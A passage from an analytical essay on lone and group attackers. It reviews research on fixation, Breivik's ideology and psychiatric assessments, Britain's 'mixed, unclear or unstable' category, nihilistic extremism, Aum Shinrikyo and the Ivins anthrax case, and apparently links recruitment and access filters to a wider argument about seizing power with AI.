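| Injustice or prejudice | 10% | 69% | 6% | 31% |
| Ignored by someone important | 0% | 19% | 85% | 22% |

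People in the "social" cluster had more often felt degraded or unjustly treated, while those in the "interpersonal" cluster had more often felt ignored or unloved. The clusters overlap, scoring only 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete separation.

Terrorists and mass murderers appeared in every cluster, though in different proportions. The comparison below adds two clusters from other parts of the analysis, one based on attack preparation and the other on contact with other people.

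| Cluster | Lone-actor terrorists | Mass murderers |
|---|---|---|
| Low stress | 59% | 37% |
| High stress, social | 35% | 37% |
| High stress, interpersonal | 6% | 25% |
| "Fixated" preparation | 3% | 25% |
| No network ties | 16% | 60% |

A sense of wider injustice was therefore about as common among terrorists as among mass murderers, but the sources less often recorded stress in terrorists' private lives. Clemmow and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of attacker have much in common, and that threat assessors could use one framework for both. The difference in stress may partly reflect news coverage. Journalists may write more about beliefs when they cover terrorists and more about marriages when they cover mass murderers, and the researchers treated anything the sources didn't mention as absent.

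The 3% is not the share of lone terrorists who were fixated, because everyone in the "fixated" cluster had both an obsession with some event or phenomenon and a history with the place they attacked. A history with the place fits a man who shoots his former colleagues better than one who attacks a stranger for a cause. Another cluster, defined by heavy preparation and two thirds terrorists, contained 21 more people with an obsession. Across the whole sample, about 58 of the 183 attackers (32%) had a reported obsession. Open sources will have missed some cases, but on this evidence fixation is far from universal even among people who attack alone.

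### Is fixation commoner among lone attackers?

None of these studies can show whether fixation is more common in lone attackers than in group actors, because none compared lone attackers with a sample of group actors. The FBI studied only people who had attacked alone, as did Clemmow and colleagues. James and colleagues excluded terrorist organisations, so they did not check whether the ETA members who killed 11 politicians during the study period were also fixated.

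James and colleagues define a fixated person as someone who pursues a cause in isolation and has never belonged to a like-minded group. This definition excludes a committed member of ETA, however obsessed he is. It also largely limits fixated attackers to loners, so we learn little from the finding that they were loners.

A broader definition, based only on the damage to a person's life, allows a fair comparison, but it could treat two different cases as the same. A member of an underground organisation may leave his job and family because the organisation requires it, while another man may lose both to a private obsession. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know whether the member could have stopped thinking about the cause if his commanders had released him.

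There is a reasonable theoretical argument that fixation should be more common among lone attackers. McCauley and Moskalenko start from the free-rider problem, in which someone who wants political change is better off letting others take the risks. Groups overcome this with rewards, punishments and loyalty to comrades. A lone attacker has none of these, so he may need an unusually strong motive of his own, which fixation could provide.

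Having a grievance probably doesn't distinguish lone attackers from group members. McCauley and Moskalenko studied cases from nineteenth-century Russia to modern jihadism and found that some people joined armed groups to avenge a personal wrong by the government. Others joined for love of someone already in the group, or for excitement, status or money. If fixation on a grievance is rarer in groups, that may be because people also join for other reasons.

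The TRAP-18 checklist could help to test the claim. Its 18 items cover ten background characteristics and eight warning behaviours, including fixation. Assessors could apply it to both lone and group attackers, but they need detailed information. Meloy and Amman considered the eight warning behaviours for their 58 attackers but had enough data to code only direct threats. An earlier analysis of 18 of the 83 people in the Secret Service project found fixation in a majority, but this is a small subset, and most of the 83 had acted alone. Specialist prison assessments like those Kenyon and colleagues used would be a more promising source of data.

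Researchers could also rate attackers on scales instead of dividing them into two kinds. Fein and Vossekuil later worked with the psychologist Randy Borum on an approach that uses three scales: how independently the attacker acted, how much direction he received, and how far an ideological grievance drove him. CNA drew on this approach to study 319 people who had carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States. Adding a scale for fixation would show whether more independent attackers are also more fixated. The existing motivation scale can't show this, because it measures how ideological a grievance is, and a person can be fixated on a grievance that isn't ideological, such as a tax bill.

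Fixation is plausibly more common among lone attackers than among group attackers, but this is still a hypothesis. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that mental disorder is more common among lone attackers, which at least comes from studies that measured both groups.

### The disordered loner and the compelled sympathiser

McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that lone terrorists may fit two profiles. The "disconnected-disordered" attacker is a loner with a grievance and experience with weapons, who often shows signs of a psychological disorder. The "caring-compelled" attacker feels other people's suffering intensely and believes he or she has a personal duty to relieve or avenge it.

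The first profile draws on *Characteristics of Lone Wolf Violent Offenders* (2013), by McCauley, Moskalenko and Benjamin Van Son. The paper compared 83 assassins and would-be assassins studied by the Secret Service with 41 people who had attacked American schools. The great majority in both samples had acted alone and over a grievance. Neither sample consisted of terrorists, so the profile describes what lone terrorists might be like if they resemble these attackers.

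The second profile comes from case histories. Vera Zasulich was a Russian activist who had been in prison and exile. In 1877 she learned that General Trepov, the governor of St Petersburg, had ordered the flogging of a student prisoner for not taking off his hat. She had never met the student. She asked her activist contacts whether any group planned to respond, and when none did, she went to Trepov's office and shot him. A jury acquitted her. McCauley and Moskalenko found no sign of psychopathology in her life before or after the shooting.

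Clayton Waagner, an American with a long record of theft, turned against abortion providers in 1999 after holding his stillborn granddaughter. He said God had asked him how he could grieve for one child and ignore millions. He stalked several doctors but could not bring himself to shoot them. In 2001 he instead sent more than 550 hoax anthrax letters to clinics.

Neither case is a clear example of a lone attack. Zasulich planned hers with a friend, Maria Kolenkina, who was to shoot a second official, and the two drew lots for their targets. Waagner worked alone, but his letters injured nobody. McCauley and Moskalenko also depend heavily on accounts of motive from attackers and their relatives, and someone who has planned to kill has good reason to claim compassion as the motive. Three selected cases can't show how many lone attackers fit the profile.

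Zasulich shows that someone can decide to attack alone without being isolated or disturbed. She had friends and political contacts, and an organisation looking for stable recruits would have had little reason to refuse her. She acted alone because she could find no group willing to act. But people who care intensely about others can still be fixated. Waagner left his wife and nine children to fend for themselves while he pursued his mission, which comes close to the damage to ordinary life that defines fixation.

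The third case, the Jordanian doctor Humam al-Balawi, shows that even an intense sense of duty may lead to little action. He had wanted to be a paediatrician, and the deaths of Palestinian children distressed him. He praised jihad online for years, and from late 2008 he spoke of a personal duty to fight, but he did not act on it for at least four months. Then Jordanian intelligence recruited him as an agent and sent him to Pakistan. There he met militants who gave him a bomb, which he used in December 2009 to kill seven CIA officers, a Jordanian officer and himself. Because a group equipped him, he was a solo actor and not a lone one. His father believed that he "would have stayed behind his computer forever" if the intelligence service had left him alone.

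## Personal and mixed ideologies: Anders Breivik and attackers without a clear cause

Vera Zasulich and Clayton Waagner acted for causes that other people had already defined. Some lone attackers instead assemble an idiosyncratic ideology, a set of beliefs that no organisation teaches, and they can do so without fixation. An attacker may combine ideas from movements that reject each other, or invent a role for himself, such as officer in an army that does not exist. He may also treat a personal grievance as part of a political story, so that he sees his own humiliation as an example of a nation's decline.

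Members of an organisation probably have more uniform beliefs than lone actors, because they learn a doctrine from the same teachers and texts, and comrades correct them when they stray. A joint attack also requires some agreement about the enemy, and people who disagree too much tend to leave. *Ideological Transmission in Extremist Contexts* proposes studying this by asking which ideas people share, how and why they share them, with whom, and in what setting. Its framework was first tried on interviews with members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group with a shared apocalyptic doctrine.

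But group members may repeat a doctrine without caring much about it. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *TikTok-era 'fast-food terrorism' is replacing ideological struggle* (2026) points out that many young people who joined the Islamic State in Syria were less interested in jihadist ideology than in adventure and violence. Their membership identified them with a clear ideology, but if one of them had attacked alone at home, investigators might have called his ideology unclear.

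### Breivik's compendium and his order of knights

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian lone actor, killed 77 people, eight with a bomb in Oslo and 69 at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya.

Shortly before the attacks, Breivik emailed a document of about 1,500 pages to roughly 1,000 people. He called it a compendium, and much of it is other people's writing. He copied whole essays by anti-Islam bloggers, especially a Norwegian who wrote as "Fjordman". He also took passages from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", and changed some of the terms Kaczynski used for his enemies.

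The compendium's main claim is that European elites were deliberately letting Muslims take over the continent. Alex DiBranco, who directs the Institute for Research on Male Supremacism, says in Texas Public Radio's *For far-right extremists, the rise of a new enemy* (2026) that Breivik also used it to blame feminism and women for the "feminization" of the West and for what he saw as a Muslim invasion. He treated his own childhood as evidence for this theory, complaining that his upbringing by his mother had lacked discipline and had partly feminised him.

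Breivik also claimed to belong to a revived order of Knights Templar, which he said he had helped found in London in 2002. He gave himself the rank of "Justiciar Knight Commander" and designed a uniform. Police found no evidence that the order existed.

Breivik's ideology was less original than the length and strangeness of his manifesto suggest. Widely read bloggers had supplied its main political claims, though none of them had told him to kill anyone. His own additions were a Knights Templar order, his rank in it, and the authority he believed it gave him to decide who should die.

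### Two psychiatric reports and a verdict

Norwegian law at the time exempted people from punishment if they were psychotic when they committed a crime, whether or not the psychosis had caused it. The diagnosis would therefore determine whether Breivik went to prison or into compulsory psychiatric care.

The court first appointed the psychiatrists Synne Sørheim and Torgeir Husby, who interviewed Breivik 13 times. In November 2011 they reported that he had paranoid schizophrenia and had been psychotic during the attacks. They regarded his belief that he could decide who should live and die in Norway as a grandiose delusion. They also treated his unusual vocabulary as a possible symptom, because people with schizophrenia sometimes invent words.

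The report provoked strong public criticism, and the court appointed a second pair of psychiatrists, Agnar Aspaas and Terje Tørrissen. They interviewed Breivik themselves and could draw on round-the-clock observation in prison. In April 2012 they reported that he had a narcissistic personality disorder with antisocial traits, but had not been psychotic. A person with a narcissistic personality disorder has an inflated sense of his own importance and little empathy. Under Norwegian law, that diagnosis did not exempt him from punishment.

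Oslo District Court had to choose between the reports, and in August 2012 its five judges unanimously found Breivik sane. They sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, which a court can extend for as long as he remains dangerous. They reasoned that Sørheim and Husby had not given enough weight to the far-right subculture he came from. Many people shared his conspiracy theory about Islam, though very few believed in fighting it with terror, and some of the words he had supposedly invented were in use elsewhere. The judges thought he had exaggerated or made up the order of knights to impress people. Health staff who had seen him regularly in prison had found no signs of psychosis.

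Breivik played down the order in his later interviews and at the trial, and the judges took this as a sign that it was not a delusion. This is reasonable, because people with delusions usually can't set them aside at will. But Breivik badly wanted the court to find him sane, since an insanity finding would have discredited his politics. He had also read the first report, so he knew which of his statements had led to the schizophrenia diagnosis. The prison staff's observations are better evidence, because it is much harder to hide a psychosis for months than during an interview.

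The disagreement between the two psychiatric reports on Breivik would have little effect on most comparisons between lone and group attackers. Both pairs of psychiatrists diagnosed him with a disorder, so a study that counts any disorder would include him either way. Researchers studying psychosis would have to decide which pair to believe. The psychiatrists disagreed even though few attackers have been assessed as thoroughly as Breivik, so researchers who infer psychosis from news reports are likely to make many mistakes.

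### Extreme overvalued belief

The psychiatrists Tahir Rahman, Phillip Resnick and Bruce Harry argued in 2016 that Breivik's case required a third category besides psychosis and ordinary political conviction. They named it "extreme overvalued belief", building on a concept the German psychiatrist Carl Wernicke introduced in the 1890s.

An extreme overvalued belief is shared by others in the person's culture or subculture, whereas a delusion is usually the person's own. The person enjoys the belief and defends it, unlike someone with an obsession, who finds the thought unwelcome and tries to resist it. Over time the belief becomes more elaborate, takes up more of the person's life and grows harder to challenge. The person has an intense emotional commitment to it and may use violence on its behalf.

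The category fits the Norwegian court's reasoning well. Assessors can use it to describe someone whose beliefs are far from ordinary without calling him psychotic. The distinction also matters for treatment, because antipsychotic medication can reduce delusions, but there is little reason to expect it to change a political belief.

The weakest part of the definition is that it relies on other people sharing the belief. Many people believed in a plot to Islamise Europe, but nobody else appears to have believed that Breivik held a rank in a secret order, so whether his belief was shared depends on which part of it an assessor examines. The internet makes this test weaker still, since almost any claim now has supporters online. A person with schizophrenia can also take up a popular conspiracy theory and hold it as a delusion, so a shared belief doesn't rule out psychosis.

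Psychiatrists don't agree on the criterion either. The glossary of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, defines an overvalued idea as one that others in the person's culture or subculture do *not* ordinarily accept. A clinician using the manual and one using Rahman's definition could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same belief.

Explaining an attack by an extreme overvalued belief also risks circular reasoning, because assessors may recognise the belief mainly by the violence that followed. The category may help a court classify someone who has already attacked, but neither it nor a diagnosis can identify attackers in advance.

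### Britain's "mixed, unclear or unstable" label

Breivik left a political programme, but officials increasingly meet people whose aims they cannot identify. Teachers, police officers and others who are worried about them refer many of these people to Prevent, the British programme that tries to steer people away from terrorism. *'Salad Bar Extremism' as White Distraction* (Meier, 2023) reports that the government renamed its "unspecified" category "mixed, unclear, or unstable ideologies" in 2018. The new name suggests a type of belief, although officials had used the category for people whose beliefs they did not know.

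According to The Conversation's *Mental health and terrorism*, the category in 2021 covered people who combined ideologies incoherently, switched between them, or whose ideology was unclear. It also included preoccupation with school massacres, the misogynist "incel" (involuntary celibate) subculture, and hatred of a particular group without any ideology. A 14-year-old who read obsessively about school shootings and an adult who had moved from neo-Nazism to jihadism would both have belonged in it.

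In the year ending March 2021, 2,500 referrals fell into this category, more than the extreme-right and Islamist referrals combined. But 205 mixed cases reached Channel, the programme's support stage, or about one for every 12 referrals, and extreme-right cases outnumbered them there. The mixed label was therefore most common at the referral stage, when officials had examined cases least closely.

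The Home Office has since used narrower categories. VOX-Pol's *Critical Reflexions on "Composite", "Fused", or "Mixed, Unclear and Unstable" Extremist Ideologies* reports that, of about 6,800 referrals in the year ending March 2023, about 37% were for people with some vulnerability but no ideology or terrorism risk, and about 18% were for people with a "conflicted" ideology. The change in categories could account for all of the difference between the 2,500 mixed referrals of 2021 and the roughly 1,200 conflicted ones of 2023, so the drop doesn't show that mixed beliefs became less common.

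Later referral totals are of little use for understanding mixed beliefs. ICCT's *San Diego as a Warning* (2026) reports that referrals reached a record high in the year ending September 2025 and that extreme-right concerns made up 20% of them. Where officials recorded an age, the largest group was 11- to 15-year-olds, far younger than Breivik, who was 32 when he attacked. Children that young often change their minds, so some of the instability in these referrals may simply reflect their age.

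Referrals are poor evidence about attackers because they show whom teachers and police officers worry about, and almost none of these people will ever attack anyone. Prevent's criteria can also exclude someone who does go on to attack. The Week's *How should we define extremism and terrorism?* reports that the teenager who killed three girls in Southport in 2024 was obsessed with extreme violence but had no clear ideological motive, and so did not meet the criteria. Policy Exchange's *Extremely Confused* says there is a case for a separate "non-extremist" programme for people like him, an idea it credits to Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing.

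### Attempts to divide up the mixed cases

American officials have used a similar category. In 2020, the FBI director Christopher Wray began to speak of "salad bar" ideology, in which people pick and choose from different belief systems, according to the GWU Program on Extremism's *The Age of Incoherence?* (2023).

Ethan Miller, who killed two people at a grocery store in Bend, Oregon, in August 2022, illustrates the difficulty. He had written that he hated everyone and everything, and his posts attacked women, ethnic minorities, the police, religion and the government's response to the coronavirus. Yet he refused to be called a white supremacist or an incel. Lawfare's *Composite Violent Extremism*, which describes the case, objects that the salad bar image implies a deliberate choice. People who repeatedly see the same hostile claims online may come to believe them without choosing an ideology.

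Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues (2023) divided such cases into four types in *Composite violent extremism*. Ambiguous extremists have no clearly recognisable ideology, and mixed extremists hold several beliefs side by side. Fused extremists merge their beliefs into something new, while convergence occurs when separate movements come together around a common enemy or interest. Breivik is closest to the fused type because he combined anti-Islam, anti-feminist and crusading ideas into one story. Miller is closer to the ambiguous type, so placing both men in a single "mixed" category would obscure the difference between them.

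Some beliefs look mixed only because officials keep them in separate categories. In May 2026 two teenagers attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego and killed three people. One of them had written that Jews were the greatest enemy and women the second greatest. DiBranco argues that hatred of women and hatred of Jews often belong to the same conspiracy theory, in which a hidden group controls society. If she is right, the attackers' ideology was fairly coherent, though an official might code it as a mix of far-right and incel ideology. Meier also questions whether the mixed category is coherent.

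### Nihilistic violent extremism and the Annunciation attack

In 2025 the FBI introduced another term, "nihilistic violent extremism", in court documents. Its definition, reproduced in Homeland Security News Wire's *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing*, covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society as a whole. They try to make society collapse through indiscriminate chaos.

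Federal authorities have applied the term to neo-Nazis, extortionists, hackers, people who make child sexual abuse material, and mass shooters. The article calls the term a contradiction, presumably because a person with political goals is not a nihilist. The original version, in Lawfare, adds that these networks overlap online and cause serious harm, but that this does not make them one kind of threat. This objection is strong because an extortionist who wants power over a victim and a gunman who wants to die famous may use the same chat groups without sharing a goal.

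The attack on Annunciation Catholic Church in Minneapolis on 27 August 2025 shows why people still find the term useful. Robin Westman, a 23-year-old former pupil of the parish school, opened fire during a school service, killed two children, injured 21 other people and then died by suicide. The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper, describes an analysis by the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, a private research group. Westman had posted videos of a handwritten manifesto and of weapons that carried slogans and the names of about 15 earlier attackers.

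The institute found "no single clear ideological motivation". It thought Westman was driven by militant accelerationism, which seeks to hasten society's collapse, by the culture around mass shooters, and potentially by nihilistic extremism. Amy Cooter, its deputy director, said that people in such cases express a mishmash of ideologies, often without seeming to believe any of them, and that the one coherent ideology is violence itself.

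The videos are good evidence that Westman knew this culture well. Writing on a weapon imitates the man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, whom other attackers had already copied. But the videos are weaker evidence of motive. Someone who writes a slogan to impress an online audience may not believe it, and someone may pick up the slogans after deciding to kill. The institute identified the main signs soon after the attack, mostly from what Westman had chosen to publish. More than six months later, the police and the FBI were still investigating.

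### A new type, a later justification or too little information

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about how to interpret mixed beliefs like Westman's. Such beliefs may be a new type of extremism, or a justification that people find after they are drawn to violence. Ideologies may also often seem "mixed" because investigators know little at an early stage.

The case for a new type rests largely on the violence-centred online communities. Xinhua's *Young people's violence without ideology poses emerging extremism threat* (2026) describes a review, led by the criminologist Adrian Cherney, of the rise of nihilistic extremism. Cherney said violence itself now appeared to be the main attraction in some cases. Young people could gain status and acceptance by joining in, and many had experienced abuse, bullying or family problems. Existing checklists may require evidence of an extremist ideology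 before anyone can intervene, so he and his colleagues recommended also looking at behaviour and a fascination with violence.

*Beyond the salad bar* (Yeo, 2026) examines Singapore's first three such youth cases, from 2025 and 2026, and recent incidents in Indonesia and the Philippines. The young people drew on Islamist, far-right, far-left and incel ideas, and spent much of their time in the "True Crime Community", an online subculture whose members admire mass killers. Many had been bullied or romantically rejected.

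Yeo proposes a "violence-first" sequence. A young person feels insignificant and wants to matter, then finds an online community that presents violence as a way to matter. He collects pieces of ideology that seem to justify the violence only afterwards. On this account, the pieces don't need to fit together because his attraction to violence doesn't depend on them. Arguing with him about Islamism or fascism would achieve little, so Yeo recommends building resilience much earlier.

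*Mental health and terrorism* made an earlier version of this argument in 2021, saying that some people in psychological crisis reach for fragments of any ideology that can express their rage. It cites Thomas Mair, a socially isolated man with a long interest in Nazism, who murdered the British MP Jo Cox in 2016. The article links his choice of victim to feelings about his mother, which is speculation. Mair is also an awkward example, because his interest in Nazism was specific and lasted for many years, which makes it hard to explain as something he picked up to justify a recent wish to kill.

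Yeo's sequence is plausible for the young people he describes, but a handful of cases from three countries can't show how common it is. The order is also hard to establish afterwards, because a teenager may encounter violent videos and extremist slogans in the same chat group on the same evening. Ellenberg (2025) argues in *The Socio-Ideological Means Model of Radicalization* that the story people adopt and the network they belong to are different in theory but inseparable in practice. Ellenberg and Kruglanski (2026) apply this view in *Socioideology* to recent trends that include lone actors and online radicalisation. If they are right, it may be impossible to say whether the community or the ideology came first.

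A new mixture of extremist beliefs may still have familiar causes. RSIS's *The "Salad Bar" of Extremist Ideologies in Youth Radicalisation* (2025) considers a 14-year-old Singaporean who had adopted several extremist ideologies, including incel ideas. It concludes that the same needs, narratives and networks explain his radicalisation and that of other young people.

### The New Zealand police study

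The best evidence that "mixed" often means "not yet known" comes from New Zealand, whose intelligence service adopted the phrase "mixed, unstable and unclear ideologies" in *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2023* (2023). *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism* (Tibby, 2026) reports on a 2025 New Zealand Police study of people with this classification. More than half lost the classification within twelve months as new details emerged. The people studied had no shared motive or uniform pattern of behaviour, and all they had in common was contact with international extremist communities online.

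Tibby concludes that the category is an administrative tool, not a type of extremist. Police use it for people whose behaviour needs attention but who don't present the coherent threat of a terrorist. He also asks whether counter-terrorism authorities should be the ones to deal with them.

These results are strong evidence against a single new type, because its members should have had more in common than the websites they used. Even that similarity may partly reflect how the police found them, since officers who look for extremists online will find people who are active there. The turnover shows that a first classification is unreliable, but it does not by itself show that everyone had a clear ideology all along. Some of those who left the category may have been committed neo-Nazis or jihadists whose beliefs were not clear from early information. Others may have been troubled or violent people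 with no political aim whom the police had mistaken for extremists. Still others may have had unstable beliefs and settled on one cause within a year.

The study doesn't conflict with *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, in which the intelligence service NZSIS more recently stated that cases fitting no distinct ideology are now commonplace. If 100 people entered this category every year, officials would always have dozens of such cases, even if half of those people left it within twelve months.

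Yeo's account may still be right about the people who stay in the category. The New Zealand study covers people the police were watching, most of whom had presumably attacked no one, whereas the violence-first sequence is meant to explain how someone comes to want to attack. To test that sequence, researchers would need dated messages and search histories from before an arrest. If Yeo is right, these records should show that an interest in killing appeared first and remained constant while the ideology changed. If the ideology came first and led to the interest in violence, the sequence would be wrong for that case.

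Westman's references to earlier killers fit the violence-first account of the Annunciation attack, but they do not show when the interest in killing began, so it is not yet clear whether that account is correct. A complete investigation might reveal an older personal grievance or a stronger commitment to one of the ideologies. If it finds neither, incomplete early information would not explain the mixture of ideologies.

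### Do lone attackers have less coherent ideologies?

None of the comparisons of lone and group attackers discussed so far measured how coherent the attackers' beliefs were. The closest evidence comes from CNA's American dataset, in which people with no known ideology had fewer connections to other extremists. But having no known ideology is different from having a contradictory one, and Breivik would count as ideological in such a dataset even though his order was imaginary.

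The definition of terrorism makes it harder to compare lone and group attackers fairly. Holbrook and Horgan (2019) point out that ideas are part of what distinguishes terrorism from other violence. An attacker without a recognisable cause may therefore never enter a terrorism dataset, which makes lone attackers look more ideological than they are. The Southport attacker, whom prosecutors did not charge with terrorism for the murders, could easily have been left out in this way. Group attackers also look more ideological than they are, because someone who attacks for an armed organisation enters the dataset even if he has no interest in its ideas, and the organisation's aims count as his.

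Lone attackers and group members also leave different evidence. Almost all the lone attackers in the FBI's study had produced writing or videos for others to see. When an organisation carries out an attack, its leaders usually issue the statement, and individual members may write nothing. Comparing Breivik's compendium with an official ETA statement would therefore set one man's personal views against a text edited by a committee. Interviews with group members would allow a fairer comparison, and might show that many hold beliefs as mixed as those of lone attackers.

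Researchers would also need a way to score coherence. One possibility is to use three kinds of "frame" from the study of social movements, which the psychologist Clark McCauley considers in a special section of Perspectives on Terrorism's *Volume XIX, Issue 4, 2025* about whether research on radicalisation can leave ideology behind. The frames cover what is wrong and who is to blame, what should be done about it, and why someone should take part. Breivik had an answer to each, and his answers fitted together, though some were fantasies. Miller named many enemies but gave little indication of what he wanted to achieve. Assessors could score lone and group attackers on these three points without first deciding which ideology they belonged to.

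Members of a group don't always share a doctrine. Homeland Security News Wire's *Remotely Coerced Violence* draws on 295 arrested offenders from 33 countries with links to the Com Network, a loose collection of online groups whose members gain status by causing harm. Neo-Nazi and occult symbols are common there, but members mostly use them for effect rather than as part of a stable political strategy. Because these groups ask members for proof of cruelty, they have little reason to care whether members hold the same beliefs.

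Online communities can also make solitary attackers resemble one another. Westman and the two San Diego attackers all marked their weapons, and the San Diego pair named their manifesto after the Christchurch killer. No organisation gave them instructions, and their ideologies may have differed considerably. But they had learned from the same earlier attacks how to present their own, and thousands of other people online could have recognised the pattern.

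## Mass-casualty weapons in a group and in one person's hands: Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins

Many of the attackers described so far used a car, a knife or a gun, which someone acting alone can usually get. Some weapons that could kill very large numbers of people are much harder to obtain. A person who wants one generally has to recruit people with the right training or already work with dangerous material.

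Groups and lone actors face different obstacles. A group faces the recruitment filter, which is the need to find other people who will take part and keep quiet. This filter includes armed organisations' screening of applicants and refusals by people the organisers approach. A lone actor faces the access filter, which is the hiring, vetting and supervision that decide who may work with dangerous material. Both filters matter to the argument about seizing power with AI, and each has failed at least once. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, found enough willing members to make and use chemical weapons. Bruce Ivins, the US Army microbiologist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, needed no recruits because his job gave him access to anthrax.

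### What Aum's members joined

Asahara Shōkō, a partially sighted man from a poor family, started a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, many of the people central to Aum's later crimes belonged to this early group. In 1987 Asahara began to teach that the world faced catastrophe, but that enough enlightened people could prevent it peacefully.

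Aum attracted young, well-educated people. The news and analysis site Fair Observer names Hayashi Ikuo, who gave up a career as a senior heart specialist, and Aoyama Yoshinobu, the youngest person ever to pass the Japanese bar exam. Other members had scientific training, and from spring 1990 some of them worked on biological and chemical weapons in secret laboratories at an Aum commune. In June 1994 members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. In March 1995 they attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring thousands.

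Aum's aims changed between its founding and these attacks. Asahara said he needed 30,000 advanced practitioners to save the world, but Aum had at most about 10,000 adherents, only a few hundred of whom renounced ordinary life. In February 1990 he and other members stood for parliament, and all lost badly. He blamed a conspiracy. That April he told followers that Aum could no longer save everyone and that mass destruction was necessary to purify the world. Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, considers Aum's failure to win a large following a significant factor in its turn to violence.

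The early members therefore joined a meditation group and never had to decide whether to join one that wanted mass destruction. By the time its leader wanted weapons, they had obeyed him for years, and many had given up their careers and families for him. A recruitment filter can't stop an aim that the group adopts after people have joined.

Aum's doctrine does not fully explain each attack. Asahara ordered the subway attack after learning that the police were likely to raid Aum's buildings, and he probably hoped to cause enough chaos to prevent the raid. An ordinary criminal gang might have had the same motive, though few gangs would have attacked a subway because of it.

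### Belief and obedience

Aum's members had to cut ties with their families and promise absolute devotion to Asahara, whom they regarded as a master of spiritual truth. These demands put most people off, so those who stayed were unusually willing to obey. Aum's recruitment therefore selected for devotion, but it did not screen out people who would kill on command.

The doctrine of *poa* made killing seem like help. It began as the belief that a spiritual master could guide a dead person's spirit towards a better rebirth. Asahara extended it to the living, teaching that someone who opposed Aum was building up bad karma and that killing him would save him from ages in hell. The doctor Nakagawa Tomomasa said he felt elated when Asahara chose him to help kill an opponent, because he took the order as a sign of how far he had advanced spiritually. The Palestinian recruits who could not say no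 to a commander reacted very differently.

Japanese commentators often explained such behaviour as "mind control". Fair Observer objects that many people left Aum soon after joining, which would be strange if its leaders could control minds. This is a good argument against the idea that Aum had a technique that worked on everyone, but it explains less about the few hundred people in the communes, where leaders had members beaten to make them perform harsher ascetic exercises. These members may have believed sincerely and also been afraid.

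None of this shows whether mental disorder was more or less common in Aum than among other Japanese people of the same age. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), the most detailed research on the group's weapons programme, relied on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. These are a good way to learn how an organisation worked, but they can't give a rate of disorder among its members. Members' careers suggest that many functioned well before they joined, but Ivins's history shows that someone with a serious disorder can have a successful scientific career.

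### The man who objected

One argument for the recruitment filter is that someone who needs many collaborators will eventually approach a person who refuses and tells the police. This nearly happened in Aum. In autumn 1988 a devotee, Majima Terayuki, died during ascetic practices that Asahara had ordered, and the leaders concealed the death. Taguchi Shūji, who had helped conceal it, lost faith in Asahara and decided to expose the cover-up. In February 1989 other members killed him on Asahara's orders.

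That November they also killed Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer working for members' families, together with his wife and infant son. Aum later attacked other dissidents and kidnapped people who tried to leave, bringing them back to the commune. Each crime also made it harder for those involved to speak out, because they would have had to confess their own part in it.

Asahara did not need all of his followers to agree to kill. If only 1% of 10,000 followers had been willing, he could have drawn on 100 people, as long as he could identify them and keep the rest from finding out. The need to recruit willing accomplices is therefore least of an obstacle for someone who already leads a large and obedient following. After the arrests and confessions of 1995, 80% to 90% of members left. Many of them may not have known about the killings or may not have been willing to accept them, although police pressure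 and public hostility also gave them reason to leave.

Asahara founded Aum, so no organisation had screened him. He only had to attract followers, and disciples described him as compassionate and good at explaining his teachings. We can learn little about the founders and leaders of armed groups from evidence that such groups turn away unstable applicants.

Aum's dependence on collaborators did hinder it in another way. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an article on the research by Yuki and colleagues, reports that senior members exaggerated the weapons programme's progress to please Asahara, and that paranoia within the group disrupted the work. Members who were afraid to disagree with Asahara were also reluctant to tell him about failures. This may have saved lives, but it resulted from fear and poor management, so a better-run group might not have had the same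 problem.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and members of the US Congress. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011) reports that 22 people were infected and five of them died. Investigators first suspected another man, whom the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) lists as eliminated as a suspect. They then focused on Ivins, who had worked at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases since 1980.

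Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had carried out the attacks, but no court tested the evidence.

The FBI had asked a committee of independent scientists to review its laboratory work, and the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) summarises their findings. The anthrax in the letters shared several genetic features with material in a flask at Ivins's institute, as one would expect if the FBI was right. But the data did not rule out other sources, and the committee decided that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Its chair, quoted by the Associated Press (2011), called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

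The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not examine the behavioural or traditional forensic evidence. Its report therefore weakens one part of the case against him but does not show that the FBI identified the wrong man.

### The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel

In 2009 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, authorised a separate review of Ivins's mental health and any lessons for preventing similar attacks. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, studied his medical records and the FBI's files. It published its findings in March 2011.

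The panel found that Ivins already had a long history of psychological disturbance and diagnosable mental illness when the institute hired him. It judged that this history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if the Army had known. CBS News reports that he had revealed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist about a year before he was hired. He gave her name on his disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records. He had also admitted to mental health professionals that he had committed break-ins.

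Lake (2012), in *Mar. 25*, a blog discussion of the case, reproduces many of the panel's numbered findings. They describe failures by nearly everyone involved in vetting Ivins:

| Who | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Ivins | Left important facts out of his reports about himself |
| Background investigators | Did not pursue inconsistencies, request his medical records or follow up incomplete answers from clinicians |
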